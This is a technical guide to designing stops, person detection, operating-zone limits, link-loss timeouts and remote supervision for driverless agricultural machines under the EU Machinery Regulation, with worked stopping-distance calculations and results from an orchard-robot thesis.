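The category numbers do not rank stops by speed or safety. For a heavy drum without a brake, category 0 gives the slowest stop because the drum coasts, while category 1 can use the drive motor to slow it. However, category 1 needs the control system to keep working during the stop, and a fault in that system may be the reason somebody pressed the button. A separate timer that cuts the power after a fixed interval, whatever the controller is doing, solves most of that problem.

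A normal stop under the Regulation must be category 0 or 1, because the energy supply must be cut off once the hazardous parts have stopped. The operational stop is category 2. The Commission's guide treats the circuit that monitors a category 2 standstill as safety-related, so the circuit needs a suitable performance level. A designer who uses category 2 to save restart time therefore has an extra safety function to design.

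An emergency stop must also be category 0 or 1. One button can trigger different categories for different parts. For example, the lamps can go out at once while the wheels brake under control. The button may also leave some parts powered. The guide mentions power that keeps a raised part from falling and cooling systems that must keep running for safety.

### The emergency stop as a backup

Beyond the holding and reset described earlier, the Regulation sets these conditions for an emergency stop:

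- People can identify it, see it and reach it quickly.
- It stops the hazardous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks.
- Nobody can engage the device without also giving the stop command.
- It works at all times and in every operating mode.
- Where necessary, it triggers or permits protective movements, such as opening rollers that have caught an arm.
- It backs up other safeguards and does not replace them.

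The last condition follows from how an emergency stop works. Someone has to see the danger, understand it, reach the button and press it. A small child will not do this, and a worker whose hands are in the header may be unable to. The guide states that an emergency stop does not provide protection by itself. A maker therefore cannot justify leaving out person detection by fitting four emergency stop buttons.

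The maker cannot leave out the stop buttons because the machine has good sensors. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2014) classes mats, light curtains and laser scanners as protective devices, which a machine needs in addition to an emergency stop. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021) similarly separates primary controls, such as lower speed and a smaller working area, from contingency controls, which limit the effects of an incident and include systems that fail to the safe state.

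The Regulation does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would be no quicker than the normal stop. The maker of a small, slow robot might claim this exemption. According to the guide, the normal stop must then be easy to find and reach, even for people who don't know the machine. The exemption therefore saves the maker very little, and they might as well fit the red emergency stop button.

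An icon on the supervisor's tablet makes a poor emergency stop because the tablet may be asleep, locked or showing a different robot. The Commission's 2014 note rejects a type of workshop switch whose stop button sits on a hinged flap, because the user can leave the flap open, so the stop is not always available. The same objection applies to an app. It is safer to specify the tablet's stop as a normal stop and provide emergency stops separately.

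### Whether the red button has to stop the wheels

Under the Regulation's chapter on mobile machinery, "Section 1.2.4 does not apply to the travelling function." Section 1.2.4 sets the rules for normal, operational and emergency stops. Read literally, the exemption means the emergency stop on a driverless harvester must stop the cutter bar but need not stop the wheels.

The old Directive had the same sentence. The Commission's guide explains that the energy supply must normally be cut off after a normal stop, whereas a mobile machine may stop in neutral with its engine running. The guide refers to the braking rules in place of section 1.2.4. These require a main device for slowing and stopping, an independent emergency device where safety requires it, and a parking brake if the machine could move off by itself.

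That reading works for a combine with somebody in the seat, because the braking rules assign the main and emergency devices to "the driver". In autonomous mode there is no driver, but the machine must still meet the general duty to be able to slow down, stop and stay put under every load, speed, surface and gradient the maker allows for. The rules on supervision and on detecting people also still apply. None of these clearly requires a button that a picker beside the machine can press to stop the wheels.

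New guidance may settle the point, but it hasn't yet. The Machinery Expert Group (2026) agreed that it could approve the Commission's new guide to the Regulation chapter by chapter. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a software company's running account of the work, reports that the group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity and control systems, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editors were still finalising the notes on autonomous mobile machines. IBF Solutions points out that even a finished chapter will not be legally binding.

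A buyer should not wait for it. The exemption only removes an obligation, so the contract can still require every emergency stop on the machine to halt both travel and tools. Someone with a foot under a wheel will assume that the red button does this. The one serious objection is that braking hard could tip a loaded machine or make a trailer swing round, a risk that a category 1 stop addresses. The specification can also cite the requirements for emergency stop controls in clause 4.19 of EN ISO 4254-1, the general safety standard for farm machinery from the European standards body CEN.

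### Where the buttons go and who can reach them

The Regulation requires controls to be outside the danger zone, except for emergency stops, because the person who needs one may already be inside it. The Commission's guide lets the maker decide the number and position of emergency stops, but the maker must consider the size of the machine, the number of operators, and where the danger zones and maintenance points are. The guide recommends extra buttons in danger zones that the person starting the machine can't see. A supervisor who starts a machine by tablet may not see any of its danger zones, so it could need buttons on every side.

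Walking time is a useful test of where to put stop buttons. Kubota's combine is 6.4 m long and 3.6 m wide, so its perimeter is 20 m. With one button in the middle of one side, the farthest person has to walk 10 m around the machine, which takes about 6 seconds at 1.6 m/s. With a button at each corner, nobody alongside is more than 3.2 m, or 2 seconds, from one. The route also matters, since a person at the left of the header should not have to cross in front of the cutter bar to reach a button on the right.

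The guide suggests bars or foot-operated devices where a machine might trap both hands, and ropes or wires where the danger zone is long. A rope might suit a picking platform with several people working along it, but would suit a spray boom less well because branches would pull the rope.

Crops and mud can also interfere with stop buttons. A vine shoot can press one, and packed straw can stop one from moving. Makers of mobile machinery therefore often put a protective collar around the button. Under the European Commission's 2014 note, a collar is acceptable if it has no sharp edges and does not obstruct the hand. A full collar is unacceptable in principle, though a maker may show by testing that a particular one is suitable. A sensible test would have someone who has never seen the machine press the button in the dark with a gloved hand.

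The usual stop button is a red mushroom on a yellow background, which people recognise without training. Workers still need to know that the driverless machine has one and where it is. Under the Australian code, owners should give everyone on site general awareness training about the hazards of these machines. People walking past on a footpath don't get this training, so the buttons have to be visible from outside the machine and not hidden by doors or folded booms.

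A stop button on the machine is hard to reach while the machine is moving, wherever the button is placed. At 12 km/h, a person walking behind the machine can't catch up, and a person in front has to approach the danger to press the button. Buttons on the body therefore work mainly when the machine is stationary or moving very slowly, or when it has already pinned someone beside one.

### Adding a wireless stop

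With a remote stop control, people don't have to walk to the machine to stop it, and a worker can halt a sprayer from outside the mist. But the radio link can fail without anyone noticing, and a remote with a flat battery looks the same as one that works. At least one set of stop buttons should therefore stay wired to the machine, and each remote needs a light or display that shows whether its stop is working.

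Under the Regulation, a failed or faulty wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and a stop command the machine has already received must stay in force if the network or power fails. In practice, the machine has to respond to a lost link by itself, so this response belongs with its automatic stops. A maker who relies on the farm's own Wi-Fi or radios should state the performance they must have, and Grain Producers Australia makes the owner responsible for auditing them against the maker's requirements.

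With several machines in one field, the remote has to identify which one it controls, and each machine must respond only to its own control units. Suppose a worker sees one of six vineyard robots heading for a colleague. Choosing the right robot from a menu takes seconds, and choosing the wrong one wastes more time. A single stop for all six is faster, and it appears compatible with the Regulation if the unit is clearly labelled as controlling the whole group. Every false alarm would then halt all six machines, some of them perhaps in awkward places, but the faster stop is worth that disruption if the machines are safe when stationary.

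When several people hold controls, the Regulation lets only one control position drive the machine at a time, but it exempts stop controls, so every stop keeps working. According to the guide, stop takes priority over start so that one operator cannot start a machine that another has just stopped.

The Regulation allows the supervisor to stop, start or move the machine remotely only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. This condition is sensible for starting, but if it were applied literally to stopping, a camera failure would disable the supervisor's stop button. Another part of the Regulation requires that nothing impede the stopping of moving parts, so the better design applies the condition only to starting and moving the machine, and keeps the stop button working even when the condition is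 not met.

### How far the machine travels before it stops

Stopping distance has two parts. The machine first covers ground at full speed while somebody or something reacts, and then slows under braking. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the total is:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

A machine travelling at 12 km/h (3.33 m/s), with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s², needs 2.8 m for braking alone. These inputs and the delays below are illustrative, and a maker must replace them with measurements from the loaded machine on the worst ground it will work.

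A remote supervisor might need 6.8 s to get a stop command to the brakes: 0.5 s for the video to arrive, 3 s to notice a person in it, 2 s to understand and decide, 0.8 s to press stop, and 0.5 s for the command to reach the brakes. An on-board sensor and controller might need 0.5 s.

| Who or what reacts | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote supervisor, 6.8 s | 22.7 m | 2.8 m | 25.4 m |
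| Person nearby with a stop in hand, 1.8 s | 6.0 m | 2.8 m | 8.8 m |
| On-board system, 0.5 s | 1.7 m | 2.8 m | 4.4 m |
| On-board system, 10% downhill slope | 1.7 m | 5.4 m | 7.1 m |
| Remote supervisor, speed cut to 5 km/h | 9.4 m | 0.5 m | 9.9 m |

If a worker steps out 10 m ahead, the machine reaches that spot in 3 seconds, before the supervisor has noticed. Better brakes would hardly help, because the machine travels 22.7 m before they come on. Even with the supervisor's delay halved, it would still travel 14 m. The on-board system stops the machine more than 5 m short of the worker.

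The machine itself therefore has to avoid collisions. At this speed, a specification is wrong if it relies on the supervisor, however attentive, to keep the machine from hitting people. The Regulation likewise requires an autonomous machine to work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or both. The supervisor's stop is still useful for problems that develop slowly, such as smoke, a growing blockage or a machine drifting out of its row.

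The 4.4 m figure is also a minimum detection range, because it assumes that the person stands still. The on-board stop takes about 2.2 s from detection to standstill. Somebody walking towards the machine at 1.6 m/s covers 3.5 m in that time, so the sensor must detect them nearly 8 m from the front edge. Bell's most robust detector for orchards found every person wearing a high-visibility vest within a range of 4 m. On the same assumptions, the kiwifruit platform needs 3.75 m to stop from its top speed of 3 m/s. That leaves a margin of 25 cm, which a person walking towards the platform would cover before it stopped.

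Monarch's trial conditions in California can be checked in the same way. The tractor was limited to 5 km/h and had to brake for people up to about 5 m away, stopping at least 2.1 m short of them. With these inputs, it would need about 3.3 m, including the 2.1 m gap, so the 5 m range was enough. At 12 km/h it would need 6.5 m, so the range was enough only because of the speed limit, which the company's petition left out.

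### Towed implements and bad places to stop

Where machines are designed to work together, the Regulation requires the stop controls, including emergency stops, to stop all related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. A tractor that brakes while its mower blades keep spinning is not in a safe state. The tractor and the implement often come from different makers and, in the EU, fall under different laws. Neither one's approval proves that the tractor's button stops the implement, so the buyer has to ask for a test of the two together.

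Towing also changes the stopping distance. For example, an 8-tonne tractor that brakes at 2 m/s² alone would slow at only 1.3 m/s² when pulling a 4-tonne implement with no brakes, because the same braking force has to slow 12 tonnes. Its braking distance from 12 km/h would grow from 2.8 m to 4.2 m. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity would reduce the deceleration by another 1 m/s², and the pair would need almost 16 m. On a 14% slope, they would not stop at all. The Commission's guide accepts towed machinery without its own brakes only if the towing vehicle can slow and stop it safely. A driverless tractor therefore needs data on the implement it is pulling, or it must limit its speed as if it were pulling the heaviest implement allowed.

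Stopping is dangerous in some places. A harvester that halts on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and it endangers whoever comes to retrieve it. A machine that stops across a public road, in a stream or in the path of another robot also creates a hazard. In a stubble fire, standing still may be the worst option.

The designer can deal with this by giving the supervisor two commands. "Stop now" brakes at once. "Stop at a safe place" lets the machine clear the crossing first, which the Regulation supports by allowing the supervisor to move the machine to a safe position. The emergency stop should never be delayed, because the person pressing it may be under the machine and the software cannot reliably rule that out. It is better to keep the planned route away from such places, or to hold the machine before the crossing until the way across is clear.

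### Reset and restart

A stopped machine becomes dangerous again when it restarts, and the Commission's guide calls unintended and unexpected starting a common cause of serious accidents. Releasing an emergency stop must not set anything moving, and as a general rule neither must closing a guard. When power returns after a failure, the control system must block any start until somebody uses the start control.

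For a driverless machine, a sound sequence after an emergency stop looks like this:

1. Somebody at the machine finds out why the button was pressed, walks round and checks underneath.
2. That person twists or pulls the button to release it. Nothing moves.
3. The engine or motor starts with the drive disengaged, since the guide requires makers to separate starting the engine from starting to move.
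4. The machine sounds a warning and waits.
5. A separate command starts the tools and the wheels, in whatever order the maker has fixed.

The first two steps rule out resetting from the tablet. A supervisor looking through the machine's cameras may not see someone lying behind a wheel, and the person who pressed the button may still need the machine to stay stopped. A wireless emergency stop needs the same rules, and a latch that survives a flat battery or a software restart. Checking in person takes longer when the nearest worker is several fields away, and that delay should be part of the decision to leave a machine working alone.

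Step 4 goes further than the law. Under the Regulation's general rule, the operator must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning early enough for people to get away. For mobile machinery, however, the Regulation requires this warning only when the machine reverses. According to the guide, the driver should usually sound any warning for forward movement. A driverless machine has nobody to do this, so the designer should make the warning automatic in both directions.

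The length of the wait before starting depends on who might be in the danger zone. A person standing in front of a combine 3.6 m wide must walk about 2 m to get clear, which takes little more than a second. Someone kneeling at the header with ear defenders on needs far longer, and someone whose sleeve has caught cannot leave at all. Under the guide, people who can't get out in time should have a way to prevent the start, such as an emergency stop inside the danger zone. On a combine, the button would be within reach of someone at the header.

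## Designing the stops the machine makes by itself

A remote supervisor reacts too slowly to keep a driverless harvester from hitting someone, so the machine itself has to start most of the stops that protect people. It needs to stop when somebody is in its way, when it nears the edge of its *operating zone* (the mapped area it may not leave), when a sensor can no longer detect its surroundings, and sometimes when it loses contact with its supervisor.

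### Protection that a remote order can't switch off

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an autonomous machine to keep performing its safety functions while it carries out a supervisor's order. The supervisor may be watching another machine or on a break, and even an attentive supervisor can make mistakes. For example, a supervisor might order a tractor to reverse to a safe position while a farm worker is crouching behind the trailer, out of the camera's view. Although the order is legitimate, the tractor must stop before it reaches the worker.

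The supervisor can order a start only while the protective devices are working, which rules out a command to ignore a detected obstacle, though many supervisors would like one. If a tall thistle sets off the detector, the machine halts at it again when restarted, even if the supervisor can see on the video that it is only a thistle. Somebody has to walk out and pull it up, or drive the machine past it. Because a single false alarm can require a trip across the farm, makers have a commercial reason to make their detectors less sensitive.

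### An enclosed zone, detection, or both

The Regulation accepts two forms of protection for a machine that travels in autonomous mode, and whether one is enough depends on the risk assessment. The machine can work in an enclosed zone whose perimeter has guards, such as fences, or protective devices, such as a light beam across a gateway that stops the machine when someone walks through. Or the machine can carry equipment that detects people, domestic animals and any other obstacle nearby that could endanger them or the machine's safe operation.

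A boundary on a digital map keeps the machine in but does not keep people out, so it does not by itself create an enclosed zone in this sense. A maker who relies on one still needs detection. Real enclosure is expensive in open country, since a square field of 10 hectares has a perimeter of almost 1.3 km. It is more realistic in a glasshouse, a yard or an orchard that already has a deer fence.

| Workplace | Likely protection | Reason |
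|---|---|---|
| Fenced orchard with nobody inside and gates that stop the machine when they open | Enclosed zone | Enough only if somebody checks that the orchard is empty before each start |
| The same orchard with pickers at work | Both | The fence does not separate the pickers from the machine |
| Open field with a footpath across it | Detection | Walkers and dogs can arrive from any side |
| Tall ripe crop beside houses | Both, or a driver | Sensors may not see a child in the crop |

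The Regulation names domestic animals, so a detector that recognises only people is not enough where a sheepdog or a cow could get in the way. Protection also has to cover everywhere the machine goes without a driver, including the trip to an automatic charging station, when the Regulation mentions that it could hit someone. The movements of a trailer or towed implement must also not endanger anyone in its danger zone, and a camera on the front of the tractor can't see a person standing where the trailer will cut the corner.

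The maker's instructions must describe the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones. A buyer can compare that description with the farm before the machine arrives.

### From sensor to brakes

Detection depends on four steps. A sensor registers something, software classifies it, a controller decides what to do, and the brakes stop the machine.

Cameras give detailed colour images, but they need light and a clean lens. A *lidar*, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies its own light and so works at night, but leaves and dust also reflect its pulses. Radar can detect objects through vegetation, and Bell's thesis on the New Zealand kiwifruit platform cites a suggestion to use it to detect people hidden by weeds. A bumper that stops the machine on contact needs no software, but a two-tonne machine moving at speed will already have injured the person it touches, so a bumper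 is useful mainly as a backup at very low speed.

Lidar also gives little information about a distant person. Bell's sensor scanned in 16 layers, 2 degrees apart. All 16 could fall on an adult standing close by, but only about five did at 10 m. The person who labelled the training data could almost always recognise someone in a single scan at 1 m, but almost never at 10 m.

The simplest way to classify an object is to treat anything inside a set volume in front of the machine as an obstacle. This detects a crouching child, a calf or a fallen crate, even if the software can't identify them. It doesn't work for a combine, which has to drive into the crop that fills that volume. The combine's software must instead distinguish a person from the crop, and it may get this wrong. A 2022 draft of ISO's standard on operating zones lists failure to detect, late detection and misclassification among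 the faults that designers have to prevent.

A designer may accept later detection by requiring several images in a row to show a person, so that the machine does not stop for a flickering shadow. If the sensor takes ten images a second and the controller waits for three, confirmation takes 0.3 s. At 12 km/h, the machine travels another metre in that time.

The maker also has to list the conditions in which the whole chain works. Engineers call this list an *operational design domain*. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for writing one for farm machines, because farming has no standard method yet. The paper describes mining guidance that includes dust, lighting and terrain among the conditions in which collision-avoidance systems have to perform reliably. It also describes two ways of reading such a list, taken from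 a format for road vehicles. A permissive list allows any condition it does not exclude, while a restrictive list excludes any condition it does not mention. Farm machinery should have a restrictive list, because a permissive list that doesn't mention fog would allow a machine to work in fog even if nobody had tested its detector in those conditions.

The machine then needs to detect when conditions have moved outside the list. A combine makes its own dust, and a following wind can blow it in front of the cameras. The designer can put a marker on the header and have the machine stop if a camera can no longer detect it. A marker close to the lens tests only for thick dust, so the designer also has to check that people remain visible at the full detection range when the marker is barely visible.

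ISO's 2024 standard on obstacle protection has clauses on detection, operational limits, monitoring and faults. Its annexes on hazard zones and detection performance give guidance but set no requirements. A table in the European edition lists the requirements of the old Directive that the standard helps to meet, and marks the Directive's section on travel as "not covered". A maker who cites this standard should therefore show separately how the machine meets the Regulation's rule on enclosure and detection.

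### How Bell tried to make the kiwifruit platform safe

Driverless vehicles are common in factories and warehouses, so Bell's project reviewed the safety standards for them first. It concluded that these vehicles' safety systems were insufficient for an environment as variable as an orchard.

The orchard platform works under hanging branches and among weeds up to 0.8 m high, on muddy, potholed ground that can slope as much as 20 degrees. Many warehouse vehicles scan a flat plane just above the floor. In an orchard, the same scanner would stop the platform for every tall weed. Rough ground would also tilt the plane. If a bump raises the platform's nose by 5 degrees, a beam that starts 30 cm above the ground is 74 cm up at a distance of 5 m, and it passes over anyone lying there.

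Earlier farm systems had other weaknesses. Bell describes an autonomous tractor with a laser scanner and a bumper at the front, but it had blind spots below the sensors, at the sides and at the rear. Another design used a laser scanner alone or together with cameras, but never the cameras alone, so one fault in the scanner could disable all of its obstacle detection.

The project required everyone near the platform to wear a high-visibility vest, and Bell used the vests as targets. Their reflective strips return a laser pulse so strongly that the lidar records them on a separate part of its brightness scale. In a first test, people in vests walked up to the platform while it was stationary, and people threw vests at it while it was moving. It made an emergency stop in all 50 attempts. More than 20,000 scans from a drive around an orchard produced no false alarms from leaves, wires or steel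 beams. In a further test on 863 sightings of people in vests at 1 to 8 m, the detector detected every one within 4 m but missed more as the distance grew beyond that.

Geometry explains the limit. A strip of width *w* is sure to catch enough of a laser beam only up to a range of

*r* = *w* / (2 tan(*α*/2))

where *α* is the angle between neighbouring beams. With strips 5 cm wide and beams 0.8 degrees apart, the range is 3.6 m. A machine at 12 km/h needs about 8 m if the person is walking towards it. That would take beams 0.36 degrees apart or strips 11 cm wide. Neither would help a child on a footpath without a vest, or a picker whose bag covers the strips.

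Bell measured the platform's stopping distance as 1.4 m at 1.4 m/s, including the safety system's reaction time. If that reaction took half a second, the platform would need about 4.7 m to stop from its top speed of 3 m/s. That is longer than the 3.75 m that generic braking figures suggest, and longer than the range at which the vest detector was fully reliable. The detector was adequate at pollination speed, but these figures don't support relying on it at 3 m/s.

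To find people without vests, Bell trained neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, and tested them on stored images and scans from orchards:

| Detector | People found | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, person anywhere in view | 267 | 18 (6%) | 2 |
| Camera, person in the platform's path | 201 | 14 (7%) | 4 |
| Lidar, distance only | 642 | 77 (11%) | 101 |
| Lidar, distance and brightness | 598 | 126 (17%) | 11 |

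These results date from 2019 or earlier, and a current network may do better. They also include no separate figures for dust or darkness. A buyer whose machine will work in dry stubble or at night, as the vineyard robots in California do, should ask for miss rates measured in those conditions.

Good results on stored images can also be misleading. Another of Bell's camera networks sorted images by whether they showed a person in the platform's path, a person elsewhere or nobody, and it classified 99.4% of the test images correctly. In an orchard, it recognised people outside the path in only 2 of 300 images. Bell suspected that those people looked too small in the pictures, or that the training images did not reflect conditions on the day. Another network, which Bell trained on street photographs instead of orchard images, mistook kiwifruit trunks for people.

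Since no single detector was good enough, Bell proposed a system in which the cameras and the lidar work through separate channels, with different software and processors, so that a fault in one is less likely to affect the other. The simplest checks, such as the one for vests, would run on simple, dependable chips. A safety controller would compare the results and trigger the stop. If one channel detected a person within 4 m and the vest detector found no vest, either the person was not wearing one or a sensor had failed, and the machine could stop in both cases. Radar, bumpers, lights, sirens, stop buttons and control over who enters the orchard would add protection.

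Bell left most of this system to future work and recommended looking at smaller robots as well. The thesis is therefore good evidence of how hard the problem is, but it does not show that a 1.9-tonne machine can work safely at 3 m/s among untrained people.

### Missed people and needless stops

Of the two lidar networks in the table, the one that used only distance missed fewer people but raised nine times as many false alarms. Bell preferred it because it missed fewer people. That is the right priority, since a miss can kill someone and a false alarm only delays work by minutes.

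The trade-off is less rigid than it appears in the table. A single rubbish bin, which had not appeared in the training data, caused 94% of the false alarms from the distance-only network. Adding the bin to the training data would probably have removed most of them without making the network miss more people. A designer should therefore find out what causes the false alarms before making the detector less sensitive.

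The most useful measure of a detection network is the share of encounters in which the machine fails to stop in time, including encounters with people who are crouching, lying down or half hidden. The miss rate for single scans doesn't give that share, because the network scans each person many times. If scans were independent, a network that misses 11% of people in single scans would miss someone three times in a row only about once in 800 encounters. But someone crouching behind a post is just as hard to see a tenth of a second later, so the network may miss them in every scan until the machine is too close.

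A machine can respond to a doubtful detection by slowing down instead of stopping. Bell used two volumes around the platform. A vest in the larger one made the platform slow down, and a vest in the smaller one triggered an emergency stop. The response can also depend on how certain the detection is. If the software detects a shape that might be a person, the machine can drop from 12 km/h to 5 km/h, which shortens its stopping distance from 4.4 m to 1.2 m. It can then scan the shape from closer up and still have time to stop. If the shape turns out to be a thistle, the machine has lost only a few seconds, and nobody has to cross the farm to attend to it.

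False stops still matter for safety. One ten-minute stop an hour takes 100 minutes out of a ten-hour day, and sooner or later somebody will tape over the sensor to avoid the delays. The specification should therefore limit false stops, and the maker should meet that limit through better training data, better sensors or lower speed. If the machine still exceeds the limit in a particular crop, it isn't ready to work in that crop.

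When a detected person disappears from view, they may have walked away, or they may have fallen below the sensor's field of view. The Regulation allows some automatic restarts if they create no hazard, so the designer has to decide what counts as evidence that the area is clear. A safe rule is that the machine may resume by itself only if its sensors have followed the person all the way out of the danger zone, and that otherwise somebody should check the area first.

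### The edge of the operating zone

Keeping people out of a machine's operating area protects them only if the machine stays inside it. ISO's 2024 standard on operating zones covers the systems that prevent "unintended excursions". The boundary can be physical, such as a ditch or a fence, or virtual. The standard does not cover public roads or how the zone is designed. A machine can therefore comply with the standard and still drive into a pond if the zone was mistakenly drawn to include it.

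The machine has to start braking before it reaches the line. The margin it needs is the sum of its stopping distance, the possible error in its position, and the distance from its positioning antenna to its foremost part. For example, a harvester travelling at 12 km/h might need about 4.4 m to stop and have its antenna 3 m behind the cutter bar. Satellite positioning with a correction signal is usually accurate to a few centimetres in the open, so the antenna must be about 7.5 m from the line when the system orders the stop. If the correction signal fails and the error grows to 2 m, the margin becomes 9.4 m.

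Farmers don't want to leave a strip that wide unharvested, so the designer can shrink it by limiting speed near the boundary. With the same brakes and reaction time, the harvester can stop within 2 m at 7 km/h and within 1 m at a little over 4 km/h. The speed limits have to be lower on wet slopes, where the machine may slide after its wheels have stopped.

Position errors are dangerous because the system that makes them may not be able to detect them. Trees can block satellite signals and buildings can reflect them. If the steering and the boundary monitor use the same receiver, a 3 m error can take the machine over the line while the monitor shows it inside. The monitor therefore needs a second source, such as wheel rotation combined with a gyroscope, or a sensor that recognises the hedge or bank at the edge. When the two sources disagree by more than the margin allows, the machine should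 stop.

Besides positioning errors, Bell's risk assessment lists errors in route planning, wrong instructions from an operator, hardware failures and loss of control on bad ground as ways a machine can end up in the wrong place. The Regulation requires that a steering failure not affect the safety of an autonomous machine, and the simplest way to comply is to brake as soon as the wheels do not follow the steering command. This helps only if the brakes work independently of the steering system.

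A machine that has crossed the line should stop its wheels and tools, alert the supervisor and stay where it is. Driving back by itself would mean relying on the position estimate that has just proved wrong. Somebody on site should drive it back under manual control and find the cause before it works again. A machine that has only lost some accuracy can slow down and widen its margin instead. If it is already too close to the line to do that, it has to stop.

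### When the connection drops

A stop command can't reach a machine if the link is broken, and the machine can't distinguish a broken link from a supervisor who is sending no commands. Designers solve this with a *validation signal*, a short message that the control unit sends at regular intervals. Each message resets a timer on the machine. If the timer runs out before the next message arrives, the machine treats the link as lost.

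The Regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to stop immediately if it receives no signal within "a specified time", or if the system detects a fault in a safety-related part. The manufacturer chooses the length of that time. At 12 km/h (3.33 m/s), a timeout of 0.5 s adds 1.7 m of travel before braking, and a timeout of 2 s adds 6.7 m. If the machine had no detection of its own, it would stop before reaching a person 8 m ahead with the shorter timeout but hit them with the longer one.

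A short timeout makes the machine stop often where the signal is poor. Suppose a dip in the field interrupts the link for one second every ten minutes. With a timeout of 0.5 s the machine stops 48 times in an eight-hour day, and with a timeout of 2 s it never stops. If each stop takes five minutes to clear, the shorter timeout wastes half the working day. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* describes an industry study that warns of poor mobile coverage and calls for machines that can process information on board and keep operating safely when the connection fails. Hexagon, which produced the study, sells positioning technology for driverless tractors, so it has a commercial interest in machines that keep running.

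The law is less clear on whether an autonomous machine may keep going when the link fails. The rule on validation signals applies to remote-controlled machinery. Under the Regulation, an autonomous machine must not be able to operate if its supervisory function is not active. On a strict reading, the function stops being active as soon as the link fails, because the supervisor can no longer receive alerts. On a looser reading, a brief gap is acceptable because the Regulation does not require the supervisor to watch all the time.

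The looser reading makes sense for gaps of a few seconds. It is much harder to defend for an hour-long gap, because a supervisor who isn't watching can respond to an alert only if it arrives. A maker should therefore set a maximum gap and justify it in the risk assessment.

How long a machine should wait before stopping when it loses its link depends on what the link protects against. A remote driver watches for hazards such as a child in the machine's path, so if the link to the driver fails, the machine has to stop at once. In autonomous mode, the on-board sensors do this job and keep working without a signal. The machine loses only help with slower problems, such as smoke, a blockage or a wheel sinking into mud. Stopping immediately then brings little benefit, and it may leave the machine on a track or in a dead spot where no restart command can reach it.

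Reasonable starting points for a specification would be:

| What the machine loses | Timeout | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driver's control | 0.5 s or less | Stop at once |
| Hand-held emergency stop that people nearby rely on | About 0.5 s | Stop at once |
| Supervisor's link in autonomous mode, with on-board detection working | 2 s, then up to 30 s more | Slow to 5 km/h, then stop in a suitable place |
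| The same link, with a fault in on-board detection | None | Stop at once because of the fault |

In the third case, the machine covers about 42 m during the 30 s at 5 km/h, which is often far enough to get out of a small dead spot. During that time it should not start a new task, cross a track or restart after a protective stop, because nobody can check its surroundings. A machine needs a shorter limit if its work involves a hazard that can develop faster, such as fire in a dry crop.

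This compromise works only as well as the on-board detection. If the detector misses people in standing crop and the risk assessment relies on a supervisor to spot them, the supervisor's link is part of the collision protection. The machine should then stop as soon as the link fails, and should already be working slowly enough for the supervisor to react in time to prevent a collision.

After a stop, the machine should not restart automatically when the signal returns. The supervisor first needs a current view of the area, because a picker may have entered a row that was empty before the interruption. If the machine has stopped in a dead spot, somebody will have to fetch it. Carrying the control tablet around the field before the first job, and marking where the signal drops, would show where this is likely to happen.

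## Supervising from a distance and keeping meaningful control

After a lost signal or a protective stop, a driverless machine often stands still until a remote supervisor decides whether it may continue. That decision depends on what the supervisor's tablet shows and how much attention the supervisor is paying. Section 3.2.4 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets the rules for this remote link, the supervisory function. The section is seven sentences long and determines most of what the supervisor's screen must show and which buttons it may have.

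### The supervisory function, clause by clause

| What section 3.2.4 requires | What it means for a harvester |
|---|---|
| A supervisory function "where relevant", specific to autonomous mode | A harvester on open land will need one, and it is not a spare set of driving controls |
| Remote information from the machine | Position, speed, faults and the state of the tools reach the supervisor |
| Orders only to stop, to start, or to move to a safe position and a safe state | No remote changes to speed, route, header height or detector sensitivity |
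| These orders only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices work | The start button stays locked if the picture or a scanner has failed |
| A complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning | A dot on a map is not enough |
| Alerts to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need the supervisor to intervene | A warning about an overheating bearing should arrive before the smoke does |
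| No operation while the function is inactive | The harvester can't begin work until the supervisor's link is running |

Because of the words "where relevant", a maker might argue that a small robot in a locked glasshouse needs no supervisor. The Regulation would still require the robot, as unsupervised machinery, to have a sound or light signal for faults that could endanger someone. The argument against needing a supervisor is hard to make on open land, where anyone can walk up to the machine.

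Some machines already go beyond this short list of orders. *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision* (Panfilov, 2017) describes a concept tractor that New Holland presented in 2016. The tractor detects obstacles, but the supervisor decides how to get round them. A harvester built this way would break the rule, because choosing a detour is not a stop or a start, and usually not a move to a safe position either. The maker would need to add a separate remote-control mode in which a driver steers the machine the whole way round. Under the Regulation, the selected mode overrides every other mode, and only the emergency stop ranks above it, so nobody can supervise and drive the same machine at the same time.

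### A complete view that nobody has to watch all the time

The Regulation defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor need not watch constantly. But the machine may run only while this function is active, and the supervisor must have a complete view whenever it is, so a complete view must be available the whole time the machine is working.

These rules are consistent if "non permanent" describes the person and "complete" describes the equipment. The machine keeps sending information, but the supervisor may look away. This reading also agrees with section 1.1.6 of Annex III, which lists "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" among its ergonomic principles for reducing an operator's fatigue and stress. The principle should apply to supervisors too, because a supervisor who starts and stops a machine is operating it.

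The Regulation is less clear on whether the complete view must always include live video. It uses "see" in the condition on giving orders but "information" for the continuous view. A maker could argue that position, speed and tool status are enough between orders, as long as video opens before the start button unlocks. That would save a lot of mobile data. The argument is weakest on "safe positioning", because a machine is not safely positioned if a walker is standing next to it, and no status display shows a walker whom the detector has missed. A more cautious design streams low-quality video continuously and switches to high quality when the supervisor opens the view or an alert arrives.

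A picture also has to be good enough to show a person. The width of somebody on the screen, in pixels, is

*p* = *W* × *s* / (2*d* tan(*θ*/2))

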